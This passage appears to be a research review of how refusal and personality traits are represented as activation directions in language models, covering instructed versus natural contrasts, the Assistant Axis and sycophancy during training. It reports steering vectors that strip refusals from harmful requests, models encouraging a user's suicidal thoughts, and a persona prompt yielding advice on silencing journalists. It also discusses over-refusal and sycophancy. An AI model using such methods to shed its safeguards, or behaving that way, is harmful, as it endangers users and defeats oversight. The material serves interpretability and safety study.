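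Joad and colleagues attribute the common trade-off to a core of shared features. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. In each of three layers of Gemma, they ranked features by how much more often they were active for refused harmful requests than for answered benign ones, and kept the top 1,000 for each category. In each layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. This overlap may overstate what the categories share. Most features are inactive on any given token, so lists this long may include many that are active for neither kind of request and could easily recur from list to list. Steering with only the top ten features per category gives better support for a shared core, because it again raised refusal and over-refusal together.

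### Changing the kind of refusal but not the topic

The categories could also differ in subject matter. Joad and colleagues checked this by having a language model label each request's subject without seeing its category. Every category covered many of the resulting 18 subjects, and the most common subject, violence and weapons, made up 12% of all requests. The categories could still contain these subjects in different proportions.

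In a second test, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 32 refused requests used to compute a direction, keeping each request's topic but changing the kind of refusal it was meant to elicit. They then recomputed the direction from the rewritten requests, used it to steer Gemma on 50 harmful requests, and counted the responses that gave the intended reason for refusing.

| Original requests | Rewritten to invite | Intended reason, unsteered (of 50) | Intended reason, steered (of 50) |
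|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Capability refusals | 6 | 26 |
| Safety | Requests for missing details | 14 | 11 |
| Safety | Refusals of unsupported media | 6 | 5 |
| Underspecified | Safety refusals | 26 | 33 |
| Capability | Safety refusals | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported media | Safety refusals | 26 | 30 |

The first row shows a large change. When asked about procedures for human taxidermy, the unsteered model's response cited its illegality, while the steered model's response cited an AI's inability to perform taxidermy. The last three rows show increases of only four to seven responses out of 50 per condition. The standard error of such a difference is about five responses if the conditions are treated as independent. The other two rows show no increase.

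Joad and colleagues conclude that directions mainly track the reason for refusing rather than the topic. The first row shows that a direction can change the stated reason without changing the subject. But the comparison is with the unsteered model, not with steering along the original direction, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rewriting. The rewriting also usually removes the harmful content when it turns a request into one that invites a capability refusal, so the test separates the kind of refusal from the topic but not from whether the request is harmful.

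### An order to refuse everything

Ordering a model to refuse can separate refusal from harmfulness, because the model then refuses harmless requests too. Siu and colleagues used a system prompt that told the model to answer every request with the same refusal sentence. Their method, COSMIC, computes a difference in means at many layers and token positions, then chooses among these candidate directions by how well they make the activations for harmless requests resemble those for harmful ones, and vice versa. COSMIC doesn't use the text of the replies, so it can run even when every reply is a refusal.

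One experiment included the order to refuse only when choosing a direction, while another also included it when computing the candidate directions. Both tested the resulting direction without the order. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each model then refused. Plain addition adds the direction at its raw length, and corrected addition also adjusts for how strongly the direction is normally present in harmless requests.

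| Model | Plain: no order | Plain: order when choosing | Plain: order throughout | Corrected: no order, or order when choosing | Corrected: order throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70% | 46% | 38% | 30% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 76% | 36% | 95% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 63% | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 83% | 98% | 46% |
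| Gemma-2-27B | 2% | 3% | 6% | 76% | 10% |

The order to refuse made little difference when it affected only the choice of layer and token position. COSMIC made the same choice as before in 10 of 12 cases. These include the case in which Llama-3.1-70B fell from 70% to 46% under plain addition. The same direction should give the same result, so the order is very unlikely to have caused that drop.

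Siu and colleagues take this robustness as a sign that COSMIC finds a model's hidden refusal behavior even when the model's outputs don't show the difference. It may equally show that COSMIC detects harm, because harmful and harmless requests still differ when the model refuses both, and COSMIC scores resemblance to harmful requests highly.

When the direction is computed under the order to refuse, the model refuses on both sides, so the contrast is close to HR − BR, which varies harm while holding refusal fixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, this direction still made the model refuse almost every harmless request, so recognizing harm may be enough to trigger a refusal in that model. In Qwen2.5-72B, refusal fell to 1%. Under plain addition, a direction from the same layer and position, chosen under the order but computed without it, produced 63% refusal.

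The collapse in Qwen may have occurred because the part of the ordinary direction that causes refusal canceled out, leaving a harm part that has no such effect. Or the model may largely stop assessing harm when its reply no longer depends on it. The order might also bring the two averages closer together, which would shorten the direction and weaken the push, since both steering methods use the direction's raw length. Rescaling the direction to the length of the ordinary one would test this last explanation. Siu and colleagues also tried to remove refusal with these directions, and again found that those computed under the order worked much less well in Qwen but often remained effective in Llama.

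None of this yields a direction for ordered refusal, because the order applies to both sides of the contrast and cancels out. An appendix by Joad and colleagues comes closer. They made one direction under a template that forced the model to reply with either agreement or a stock refusal. In both models they tested, it removed refusal less well than an ordinary direction. The comparison is direct, but the evidence is limited. The one-line description doesn't make clear whether the template dictated the reply or let the model choose. The refused requests were also harmful, so the confound remains.

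A cleaner contrast would use only harmless requests and give each the same order, for example to decline questions about animals and answer questions about plants. Half of the data would swap the two topics so that the effects of the order and the topics cancel out. Researchers could compare the resulting direction with BR − BC in the same model, at the same layer and position.

### Questions that a picture can't answer

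Harmless questions can also produce natural refusals. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that read images as well as text, using harmless questions that the accompanying picture can't answer. These questions rest on a false assumption, depend on missing context, call for an opinion or describe an object too vaguely.

With no instruction about refusing, the models refused 14–35% of the 900 test questions. Suresh and colleagues used separate questions to compute a direction, subtracting the average activations before answers from those before refusals. Both groups had the same mix of question types. This is a natural contrast, sorted by how the model responded, and every request in it is benign. The contrast could still reflect how obviously unanswerable a question is, since the model presumably refuses the most obvious cases.

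Tests of the direction used either no instruction or one of three instructions, placed before or after the question. Telling the models to refuse when the picture gives too little evidence raised the refusal rate by 19 to 45 percentage points. A general instruction to refuse questions that should not be answered raised it by 18 to 41 points. An instruction to refuse dangerous requests, which doesn't fit these questions, changed it by −2 to +13 points.

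The direction increased refusal in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, by 1.1 to 15.1 points, and 20 of the 21 confidence intervals excluded zero. In the two conditions with controls, it increased refusal by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than a random direction and one made from shuffled labels. The models never refused to describe a picture, which is some evidence against over-refusal, although this is an easy request and the steering was much weaker than the strongest used by Joad and colleagues.

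A natural refusal direction can also work on instructed prompts. When the evidence instruction came before the question, the direction added 8.3, 3.9 and 9.7 points in the three models, compared with 8.0, 4.4 and 5.2 without any instruction. The instruction and the direction may work through separate mechanisms, or both may increase the same readiness to refuse, with the instruction alone not raising it to its maximum. A direction made from the instructions would help decide between these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

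### Readiness to refuse or a better judgment of harm

If an order merely makes refusal more likely, it should raise refusals of safe and unsafe requests together. If it improves the model's judgment of harm, the two rates should move apart. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe ones, and let z convert a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Then

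d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first measure, d′, is higher when a model's refusals better distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion c is lower when the model refuses more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models system prompts with eight different priorities, each at three levels of explicitness. The average criterion fell from 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering to 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing unsafe requests, a drop that occurred in all 13 models. More explicit prompts also lowered the criterion, from 0.506 to 0.363. Average sensitivity (d′) changed much less, ranging from 2.25 to 2.46 across the priorities, and explicitness had no significant effect on it.

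If d′ stays at its overall average of about 2.37, moving the criterion from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusal of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and over-refusal from 4% to 7%. The model refuses more unsafe requests without getting better at distinguishing them from safe ones.

The same formulas give different results for steering. In Joad and colleagues' series for Gemma, d′ is 2.0 to 2.5 for all 11 directions at the weakest strength and 1.1 to 2.2 at the next. Adding a refusal direction to every request therefore seems to make refusal less selective between safe and unsafe requests, as well as more likely. But the steering also shifted the criterion much further than any of the system prompts did, and instructions that shifted it as far might have the same effect.

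Gupta and Tanwisuth measured only behavior, and their estimates for the three proprietary models are based on 28 to 30 requests each. Their prompts about refusing let the model decide what was unsafe, whereas the order in *COSMIC* dictated the reply.

### A persona that complies

An instructed persona can affect refusal even when its instructions don't mention refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) made a persona vector for compliance from opposing system prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared it with a refusal direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests, with both read at the last prompt token in the same layer. The cosine similarity between the two was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, while cosines with a random direction stayed below 0.05 in absolute value.

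Reversing the compliance vector gives a direction toward instructed non-compliance, which has cosines of 0.18 and 0.28 with natural refusal. These are the closest values in these studies to a cosine between instructed and natural refusal. They are low, but they don't show that the instruction is responsible, because the natural contrast also involves harm and Zhong and Li didn't report a cosine between two natural refusal directions from different data.

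Adding the compliance vector nonetheless eliminated nearly all refusals of harmful requests in Llama and about half of them in Qwen. More than half of Llama's replies were then incoherent or otherwise degenerate, so not all the lost refusals became compliance. Zhong and Li argue that the vector overlaps too little with the refusal direction to cancel it directly. However, 18–28% of the vector's length points against refusal, so adding it with enough strength could still cancel much of the refusal direction.

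They propose that the model computes refusal first and that its persona later determines whether the refusal appears. Their best evidence is that adding the refusal direction in late layers restored some refusals, whereas adding it in an earlier layer didn't. Removing the persona component also restored refusals, but this is weaker evidence because, in Llama, removal worked best at the layer where they had just added the persona vector, so it only undid the steering. It failed at an earlier layer, before the vector had been added. They added the persona as a vector in all these tests, so the results don't show whether a system prompt that asks for a compliant character acts at the same stage.

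### Whether orders and judgments of harm share a mechanism

Obeying an order to refuse and judging a request harmful probably begin as different processes in the model and converge before it replies. The direction that Siu and colleagues computed under the order still caused refusals in Llama, so the model still distinguished harmful requests while it obeyed. System prompts changed how readily models refused but had little effect on how well they told safe requests from unsafe ones, as we'd expect if the prompts acted after the judgment of harm. Suresh and colleagues found that a direction computed from uninstructed refusals of harmless requests still works when instructions have already raised the refusal rate.

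It is harder to say how much the two routes to refusal share after they converge. Joad and colleagues found similar trade-offs, which could come from a shared readiness to refuse or from separate routes that end in similar sentences. Steered models gave different reasons for refusing, which suggests that much of the difference between the routes persists into the reply. The Qwen results also make the question harder to settle, because the direction computed under the order to refuse lost nearly all of its effect in the larger model.

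The answer probably also depends on what the model is ordered to do. To follow an order to refuse unsafe requests, a model must judge which requests are unsafe. It doesn't need that judgment to repeat a fixed sentence, and it might obey an order to do so much as it would obey an order to repeat any other sentence. Directions from these two kinds of order could differ from each other as much as either differs from the direction for natural refusals.

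## Personality traits that are default, latent or refused

Models both refuse and comply often enough that researchers can collect examples of each without instructing the model to produce them. The same is true of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers in some models. This doesn't work for many personality traits, because a chatbot is nearly always patient, for example, and almost never hostile. It may also decline to act out a trait when told to. The contrasts researchers can build therefore depend on how often a model shows a trait and whether it will show it on request. None of the studies below computes both an instructed and a natural direction for the same trait, but two take a direction made mostly from one kind of example and test it on behavior of the other kind.

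### Sorting 53 traits

Zeng and colleagues made persona vectors for 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They steered with each vector and had a language model score the responses from 0 (trait absent) to 100. They labelled each trait by its baseline B and its gain Δ. B is the average score without steering, and Δ is the rise in that score at the strongest setting, α = 2.5, averaged over the layers tested.

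- A trait is natural if B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10.
- It is steerable if B is below 70, Δ is at least 10 and the score tends to rise with α in at least one layer.
- It is intractable if B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or if the model won't produce usable positive examples.

A "natural" trait in this sense is one the model shows by default, which often makes it a poor choice for a natural contrast.

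| Kind of trait | Traits | Qwen: natural / steerable / intractable | Qwen: average gain | gpt-oss: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's manner | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 18.4 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General personality and style | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" | 11.3 |
| Teaching young children | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 8.1 | 7 / 1 / 0 | 3.7 |
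| Working as an agent | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 3.8 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 2.4 |

The default traits closely resemble those that developers train assistants to have. All nine agentic traits, such as resourceful and ethical, are defaults in both models. A psychologist who hadn't seen the steering results judged seven of the 17 clinical traits desirable. Six of those seven are defaults in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits is. Steering had its largest effects on traits that are not defaults. Hyperbole increased the most, by 42 points in Qwen and 46 in gpt-oss.

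The labels are rough, and some follow almost automatically from the scale. A trait with a baseline of 95 can gain at most 5 points, so it counts as natural whatever its vector does. Steering away from the trait would show whether the vector controls it, but Zeng and colleagues didn't do this systematically. They also didn't compare the vectors with random ones, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own responses as well as Qwen's. The baseline also depends on the questions. For example, one humor question is "Tell me a joke", which would give almost any chatbot a high humor score. Moving the baseline cutoff by 5 points in either direction changed no labels, but moving the gain cutoff by 5 points changed up to ten labels per model.

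### What each kind of trait leaves to compare

A natural contrast needs some responses that score high on a trait and others that score low, and an average score doesn't guarantee that both exist. In Qwen, the unsteered scores for a trait had a standard deviation of about 12 points, averaged over the 22 traits with full records. If a default trait such as patience averages 90, a response has to be more than three standard deviations below the mean to score under 50. Researchers would find few impatient answers, and those would probably come from unusual questions.

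Hostility has the opposite problem. The closest trait in the survey is "angry", which covers irritation, hostility and aggression, and which is steerable in Qwen. Suppose that 2% of a model's ordinary responses are hostile. Collecting 500 of them, the number that Baez and colleagues used for each side of their sycophancy contrasts, would take about 25,000 responses. Having plenty of friendly responses doesn't make up for the shortage, because the noise in a difference in means has a squared length of about

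σ² (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where σ² is the average squared scatter of a single response. With 20 hostile and 980 friendly responses, this is 0.051σ², no better than with 39 of each. The hostile ones are also likely to be replies to insults or other provocation, so the direction would partly represent being provoked.

An order removes the shortage and puts every question on both sides, which is why researchers usually order rare traits. But the two orders rarely do equal work. If d is the average activation of the model's default responses, and h₊ and h₋ are the averages under the two orders, then

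v = h₊ − h₋ = (h₊ − d) + (d − h₋)

A model that is already patient hardly changes when told to be patient, so the "patience" vector is mostly the change caused by telling it to be impatient, with the sign reversed. The hostility vector is mostly the change caused by telling the model to be hostile, because telling it not to be hostile has little effect.

It is possible to measure how lopsided a vector is. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compute where a model's neutral state lies between the two instructed poles:

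share = ((d − h₋) · v) / (v · v)

They use a neutral prompt to obtain d and convert the share to a personality score. If responses are judged to score 10 for extraversion when the model is told to be introverted and 90 when it is told to be extraverted, a share of 0.25 gives the model a score of 30. A share close to 0 or 1 means that one of the two instructions accounts for nearly all of the vector. The formula leaves out any distance between the neutral state and the line through the poles, so it can't show whether both instructions also moved the model in some other direction.

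Models refuse to express some traits even when instructed to. When the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, gpt-oss-20b refused to produce positive examples, so Zeng and colleagues had an empty instructed set. A naturally elicited set would presumably be empty as well, and keeping the refusals as positive examples would give a direction for refusal rather than the trait. Researchers can sometimes compute the vector in a fine-tuned variant that does produce examples, then use it in the original model.

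The label "intractable" also applies to four other general traits in gpt-oss, for a different reason. The model produced enough examples of the instructed contrast to compute a vector for each trait, but steering with the vector barely raised the trait.

### The default assistant among instructed roles

If most persona vectors compare an instructed departure from the default with something near it, the default's position among the characters a model can play matters. To find that position, Lu and colleagues instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 characters each, computed role vectors and ran a principal component analysis on them. They then projected the default assistant's average activation onto the components.

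The default assistant lies almost at one end of the first component. On a scale from 0 to 1, with the most extreme roles at the two ends, it is 0.03 from the nearer end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the other nine components examined. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants are near the assistant's end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters are at the far end. The ranking of roles is very similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92.

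The largest difference among instructed characters seems to be how far each departs from the assistant, though the data may exaggerate this. When a model only partly took on a role, for instance by still identifying as an AI, Lu and colleagues made a separate vector for those responses. Many roles therefore contributed both a full and a partial vector, which adds variation in how far the model was playing a role.

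The first component of the 240 trait vectors similarly runs from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. Persona vectors for two different unusual traits may therefore resemble each other partly because both point away from the assistant.

### Drift when nobody assigns a role

Lu and colleagues tracked such departures with the Assistant Axis, which they defined as the default average minus the average of all fully played roles. The role-playing was instructed, but the default responses were nearly uninstructed, since they came from runs with no system prompt or with prompts such as "Respond as yourself". The axis could therefore reflect the effect of having a role prompt as well as the change of character.

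The models under study also moved toward the instructed roles in conversations with no system prompt, so a role prompt can't explain the movement. Three other language models played the users, in 100 conversations per subject of up to 15 turns each. The models under study stayed near the default when the conversation was about coding or writing, but moved much further toward the instructed roles in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. All three models under study did this with all three simulated users.

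The subject of the conversation might explain where responses fall on the axis. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the next response's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous response. The model seems to react to each message more than it slides gradually out of character. The messages with the strongest effect asked what the model's experience was like, requested a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional distress. Good answers to these messages will be more intimate or poetic than coding help, even if the model is still acting as the assistant. Lu and colleagues made the axis by comparing role and default answers to the same questions, which mostly removed the effect of subject matter, but that effect remains when therapy is compared with coding.

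Preventing the movement gives better evidence that the axis matters. With v as the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, Lu and colleagues changed activations by the rule

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

This method leaves an activation unchanged if its projection is above the threshold τ and otherwise raises the projection to τ. Applied in several layers at once, it cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that tell a model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests, without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

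Lu and colleagues also replayed conversations in which no one had assigned the model a role. In one, Qwen had assured a user with growing delusions about AI sentience that they were touching something real. In another, Llama had encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. With the rule in place, Qwen hedged, and Llama recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people. A direction from a half-instructed contrast can therefore change uninstructed behavior. The evidence is only a few conversations, which Lu and colleagues chose because the model had behaved badly and also used to check their settings. The replays don't show how often the rule would help in ordinary use, or whether limiting some other direction would work as well.

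A model's distance from the default assistant along the axis doesn't determine which character it adopts. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen different roles and then asked it harmful questions. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A monitor based on the axis could flag a change of character without detecting any particular trait.

### The same trait under different personas

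Researchers usually compute trait vectors starting from the default assistant, but both a trait's direction and its usefulness for steering and detection change when the model plays another character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that these differences were consistent across traits and personas.

This comparison is between contexts within one method, not between instructed and natural contrasts, but it poses a problem for both. A natural contrast from the default assistant may work poorly once a conversation has drawn the model into another character, which is when a monitor for unwanted traits would be most useful. With an instructed contrast, the instruction itself can also change the character. An instruction to be assertive might produce an assertive assistant in one model and a domineering executive in another, and the resulting vectors would belong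 to different contexts. Tan and colleagues' supplied-answer directions shifted similarly when a prompt changed how the model behaved.

### Preferences that carry over to other characters

Results on model preferences are more favorable, because a direction found in the default assistant remains partly valid for characters with very different aims. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to complete. They calculated a utility for each task from these choices, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers the task, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from activations. They used no persona prompt when training the probe, so it reflects the model's own uninstructed choices. Testing it on prompted characters therefore measures transfer from natural to instructed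 data.

One of the six characters was a sadist who enjoys suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting. Its utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. When the assistant's probe was applied to the sadist's activations, its predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the sadist's own utilities. That is weak prediction, accounting for about 6% of the variation, but a probe that only predicted the assistant's preferences should have produced a slightly negative correlation. Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on each of the other characters. In all 42 pairings of one character's probe with another character, the probe predicted preferences better than expected from the similarity of the two characters' tastes.

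Steering had a much larger effect. Adding the assistant's preference direction over one task's words and subtracting it over the other's moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to 95%, averaged across the six characters. The sadist would choose a harmless task over a harmful one when steered toward the harmless one. This is evidence against the idea that the direction only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

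The representation isn't the same for every character, though. When Gilg and colleagues applied one character's probe to another character, its predictions correlated more strongly with the first character's preferences (0.67 on average) than with the second's (0.43). The conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes the representation as largely shared across personas, but these numbers better fit the revised paper's conclusion that some preference information transfers.

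The probes' weights had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09, so a comparison of directions could easily miss even this partial transfer. Probe weights depend on how the activations vary as well as on the gap between high and low utilities, and different weights can give similar predictions.

When Gilg and colleagues steered open-ended answers, the direction that carries over between characters seemed to make the sadist more evil and a contrarian more contrarian, but it didn't make the default assistant measurably more evil. This direction isn't a personality trait, and may represent something like "good according to the current character". Its effect on behavior can then reverse from one character to another while the direction stays the same, so a shared component of this kind would be no use for detecting evil.

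A character that comes from training may share less with the default assistant than a prompted one does. After Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, probe transfer between the sadist and the default assistant was close to zero in both directions (−0.10 and +0.05). However, a probe from the default Llama-3.1-8B did transfer to versions of that model trained to have other characters. The sadist result could be due to the training or to the model, since the comparison among prompted characters used Gemma, and steering with the preference direction also failed in Qwen-3.5-122B.

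### Acting and caricature

A direction extracted by instructing a model to be evil may capture how the model plays a villain rather than what happens inside it when it causes harm unprompted. Such instructions encourage melodrama. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), one description of an evil character has him speak "with a quiet malice" and find satisfaction in others' pain, while the contrasting description just gives him a strong ethical compass. The two descriptions therefore differ in theatricality as well as in morals. A model that gave dangerous advice in a bland, professional tone would resemble the evil character in its morals but not in its theatricality.

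Some evidence suggests that playing a role involves features of its own. *The assistant in disguise* sorts a model's internal features by what steering with them does. It describes a group that makes text more vivid by adding literary and poetic devices, and most of these features belong to role-play and story settings. Lu and colleagues found that steering two of their three models far from the assistant produced a mystical, theatrical voice, even when the prompt had assigned an ordinary profession. Hyperbole, a kind of exaggeration, was the trait with the largest gain in both of Zeng and colleagues' models.

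Models can also give up role-played beliefs easily. In *When role playing do models believe what they say*, a character who believes in the luminiferous aether (a substance that physicists once thought carried light) admits under questioning that he doesn't understand the subject. Under the same pressure, models that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned maintained their misaligned claims about half the time. This suggests that models maintain a character's claims more firmly when the character comes from training than when they are playing a role.

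The usual reply is that the assistant is also a role. According to Anthropic's persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training selects one of them as the assistant. A model may then produce default and assigned characters through largely the same mechanisms. Lu and colleagues provide some support for this. They ran Gemma's role-played responses through the version of the model from before assistant training and found nearly the same main components. This shows that the earlier version could already represent the differences between characters, though both versions were given the same text, which would itself have contained many of those differences. The drift experiments and the preference probes are stronger support, because in both, a direction transferred between assigned and default behavior.

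The two positions are compatible. Suppose that taking on any assigned character adds a vector a to the activations, and that a trait adds t. If both sides of a contrast require acting, a cancels. But a polite model doesn't need to act in order to obey an order to be polite, so for rudeness we get

v = t + a

If instructed and uninstructed behavior share mechanisms, that would explain why the trait component, t, works on uninstructed behavior, though the objection would still be right about the acting component, a. By this reasoning, acting contaminates a vector most when one pole of the trait is the model's default, as it is for most traits in Zeng and colleagues' survey.

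Their experiments with pairs of traits give a rough estimate of the size of a, the acting part of a vector. They steered Qwen with two persona vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits came out much weaker than when steered alone, and all 40 combined two steerable traits. If each vector contains a, adding both pushes the model along a twice, which might weaken the traits. But the two vectors in these pairs had an average cosine of only 0.24. Even if they had only acting in common, and their trait parts were equally long and perpendicular to it, a would be 56% as long as the trait part, t. Some of the pairs, such as angry and evil, also share real hostility, so less of their similarity would come from acting. This estimate covers only acting that is the same for every character. It leaves out anything specific to playing a villain, which may be the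 larger part of the caricature.

### When a character changes the voice but not the conduct

The strength of the acting objection depends on how deeply an instruction changes the model. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues) measured this with 30 test items, using only the model's answers and not its activations. One score, persona-adoption depth, reflects whether the model identifies as the character and keeps doing so under pressure. Another, value drift, mostly reflects whether the model becomes more willing to give harmful or misaligned answers. The paper tested four characters (Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie) on GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B, and added two from other researchers' work.

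Most combinations had high depth and little drift, and none had high drift without depth. Spiral, a mystical persona that a short prompt can bring out in GPT-4o, scored 0.81 for depth but refused all 40 harmful requests. A model can therefore take on a character's voice and name while its conduct hardly changes, as we would expect if the acting objection were right.

Instructions can have a deeper effect than that, however. When a two-sentence system prompt told GPT-4.1 to be Voldemort, it gave advice on silencing critical journalists. When given only biographical examples, the same model also called itself Voldemort but refused to answer the question. The system prompt affected every measure of identity at least as strongly as ordinary fine-tuning did, although fine-tuning caused more drift on a few measures of values. Depth under system prompts also varied widely between models, with Claude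 Haiku 4.5 reaching only 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama.

These scores are sensitive to the method. Most combinations had only eight samples per item, and replacing leading questions with open ones cut one measure of in-character rationalization from 0.94 to 0.55. Low drift for a benign character such as Curie means little, because the score counts only movement toward harm. A reader's comment on the post cites earlier work in which trained characters resisted adversarial prompts much better than prompted ones did, as the example of the role-played believer in the aether suggests they would.

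For traits that are ways of speaking, acting out the trait is largely the same as having it. A model instructed to write sarcastically is being sarcastic, and its vector should be informative about sarcasm in other settings, apart from the effects of the instruction itself. The objection that the model is only acting has more force for traits that concern values. If a judge gives villainous language a high "evil" score, the positive set can fill up with responses in which only the voice has changed. Scoring voice and conduct separately before computing the vector would reduce this problem.

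To measure the effect of acting directly, researchers could start with a trait that the model shows in only some of its ordinary answers, such as assertiveness in some models. The model would answer the same questions as the default assistant and as a character unrelated to the trait, such as a gardener. Sorting each set of answers by whether they are assertive would give one natural direction for the assistant and another for the character. Instructing the model to show the trait in each context would then show how much of an instructed vector comes from the instruction and how much from playing a part.

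## Whether trait directions track changes during training

Ordinary training can make a model more sycophantic or less likely to refuse without a system prompt telling it to be. If a direction represents a trait, the model's activations should move along it when training changes the trait. None of the studies below tracks directions from both instructed and natural contrasts through the same training run, so they provide only indirect evidence on how the two compare. Only one, a student project, measures both behavior and projections on a model's own responses before and after training.

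Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example replies. Preference training then uses pairs of replies, one accepted and one rejected, to make the accepted reply more likely relative to the rejected one, often by direct preference optimization (DPO). Some developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

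### Persona vectors during pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* followed instructed directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do. They discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't show the trait, then took the usual difference in means.

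Usable trait vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. The model may have represented the traits earlier, but the method only works once a model can write coherent text. Steering toward evil had nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humor was still barely steerable at the end of pretraining.

Vectors from early in pretraining also steered the finished chat model, which had been further trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the same trait's vector at the end of pretraining, and vectors from later checkpoints generally steered the finished model more strongly. Most of the results held for a second model, Apertus-8B, although its earlier vectors for the evil trait had almost no effect on the chat version.

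These experiments measured how well the vectors steer the model, but didn't test whether projections of ordinary responses onto them track its behavior. The closest evidence is the share of continuations that showed a trait when the prompt described it. This share generally rose during pretraining, but some vectors from checkpoints where the share was low steered as strongly as later ones. A direction can therefore steer a model before the model expresses the trait reliably.

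Steering with the same vectors had less effect on impoliteness after SFT, and less on evil and sycophancy after DPO. The final reinforcement learning stage made little further difference. But these figures measure how much a fixed amount of steering changes the model's behavior, and that effect could shrink even if the unsteered model showed the trait just as often. The test also changed between the base model and SFT, from continuing text about Alex to answering in a chat, so the format may explain part of the change at that stage.

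The instructed examples also changed during pretraining. Sadism became more common in the evil continuations early on, and indirectness became less common in the sycophantic ones. If researchers recompute a direction at each checkpoint, it can move because the model's representation of the character has changed. The direction also depends on the format of the prompt. Evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5, although each could steer responses in the other formats.

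### Training against a judge's sycophancy score

A 2026 student project at Stanford tested whether a persona vector for sycophancy follows behavior during reinforcement learning. The project extracted the vector from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using opposing system prompts, then trained the model on multiple-choice science questions in which the user always states a wrong answer as their belief. One version rewarded only correct answers. A second subtracted from that reward a judge's score for how much the response deferred to the user, and a third also subtracted the projection onto the persona vector.

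The table shows changes from the original model on 200 held-out questions. The judge's scale runs from 0 to 100, and the original model's projections had a standard deviation of 2.22.

| Reward | Correct answers (points) | Judge's score | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | +3.5 | −2.97 | −0.06 |
| With judge's penalty, first run | +5.0 | −4.43 | +0.29 |
| With judge's penalty, second run | +8.0 | −7.48 | +0.22 |
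| With judge's and projection penalties | +0.5 | −1.69 | −2.76 |

With the judge's penalty, the text became less deferential, but the persona-vector projection moved toward sycophancy. This shift was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, but it was statistically significant in both runs. The model also chose the correct answer more often, although the user always favored the incorrect one. This suggests that the judge was right and the projection was misleading.

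A change in projection can come from different text or from a change in how the model processes the same text. Let p(M, x) be the average projection when model M reads responses x. If M₀ and x₀ are the original model and its responses, and M₁ and x₁ are the trained ones, then

p(M₁, x₁) − p(M₀, x₀) = [p(M₀, x₁) − p(M₀, x₀)] + [p(M₁, x₁) − p(M₀, x₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new text, and the second is the effect of the changed model. In the first run with the judge's penalty, these were +0.32 and −0.03, so nearly all of the increase came from the text, on which the judge's and the persona vector's scores disagreed.

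The instruction part of the vector could explain this. If an instructed direction is t + i, as in the earlier worked example, then activation changes of Δt along t and Δi along i change the projection by (Δt + Δi)/√2. If training lowers the trait part by 1 but raises the instruction part by 1.5, the projection rises by 0.35 even though sycophancy has fallen. The system prompts used to build the vector include instructions for praise, validation and rapport as well as agreement, so a response that acknowledges the user warmly before rejecting the answer might raise the projection in this way. The project didn't test this explanation or check whether changes in response length mattered.

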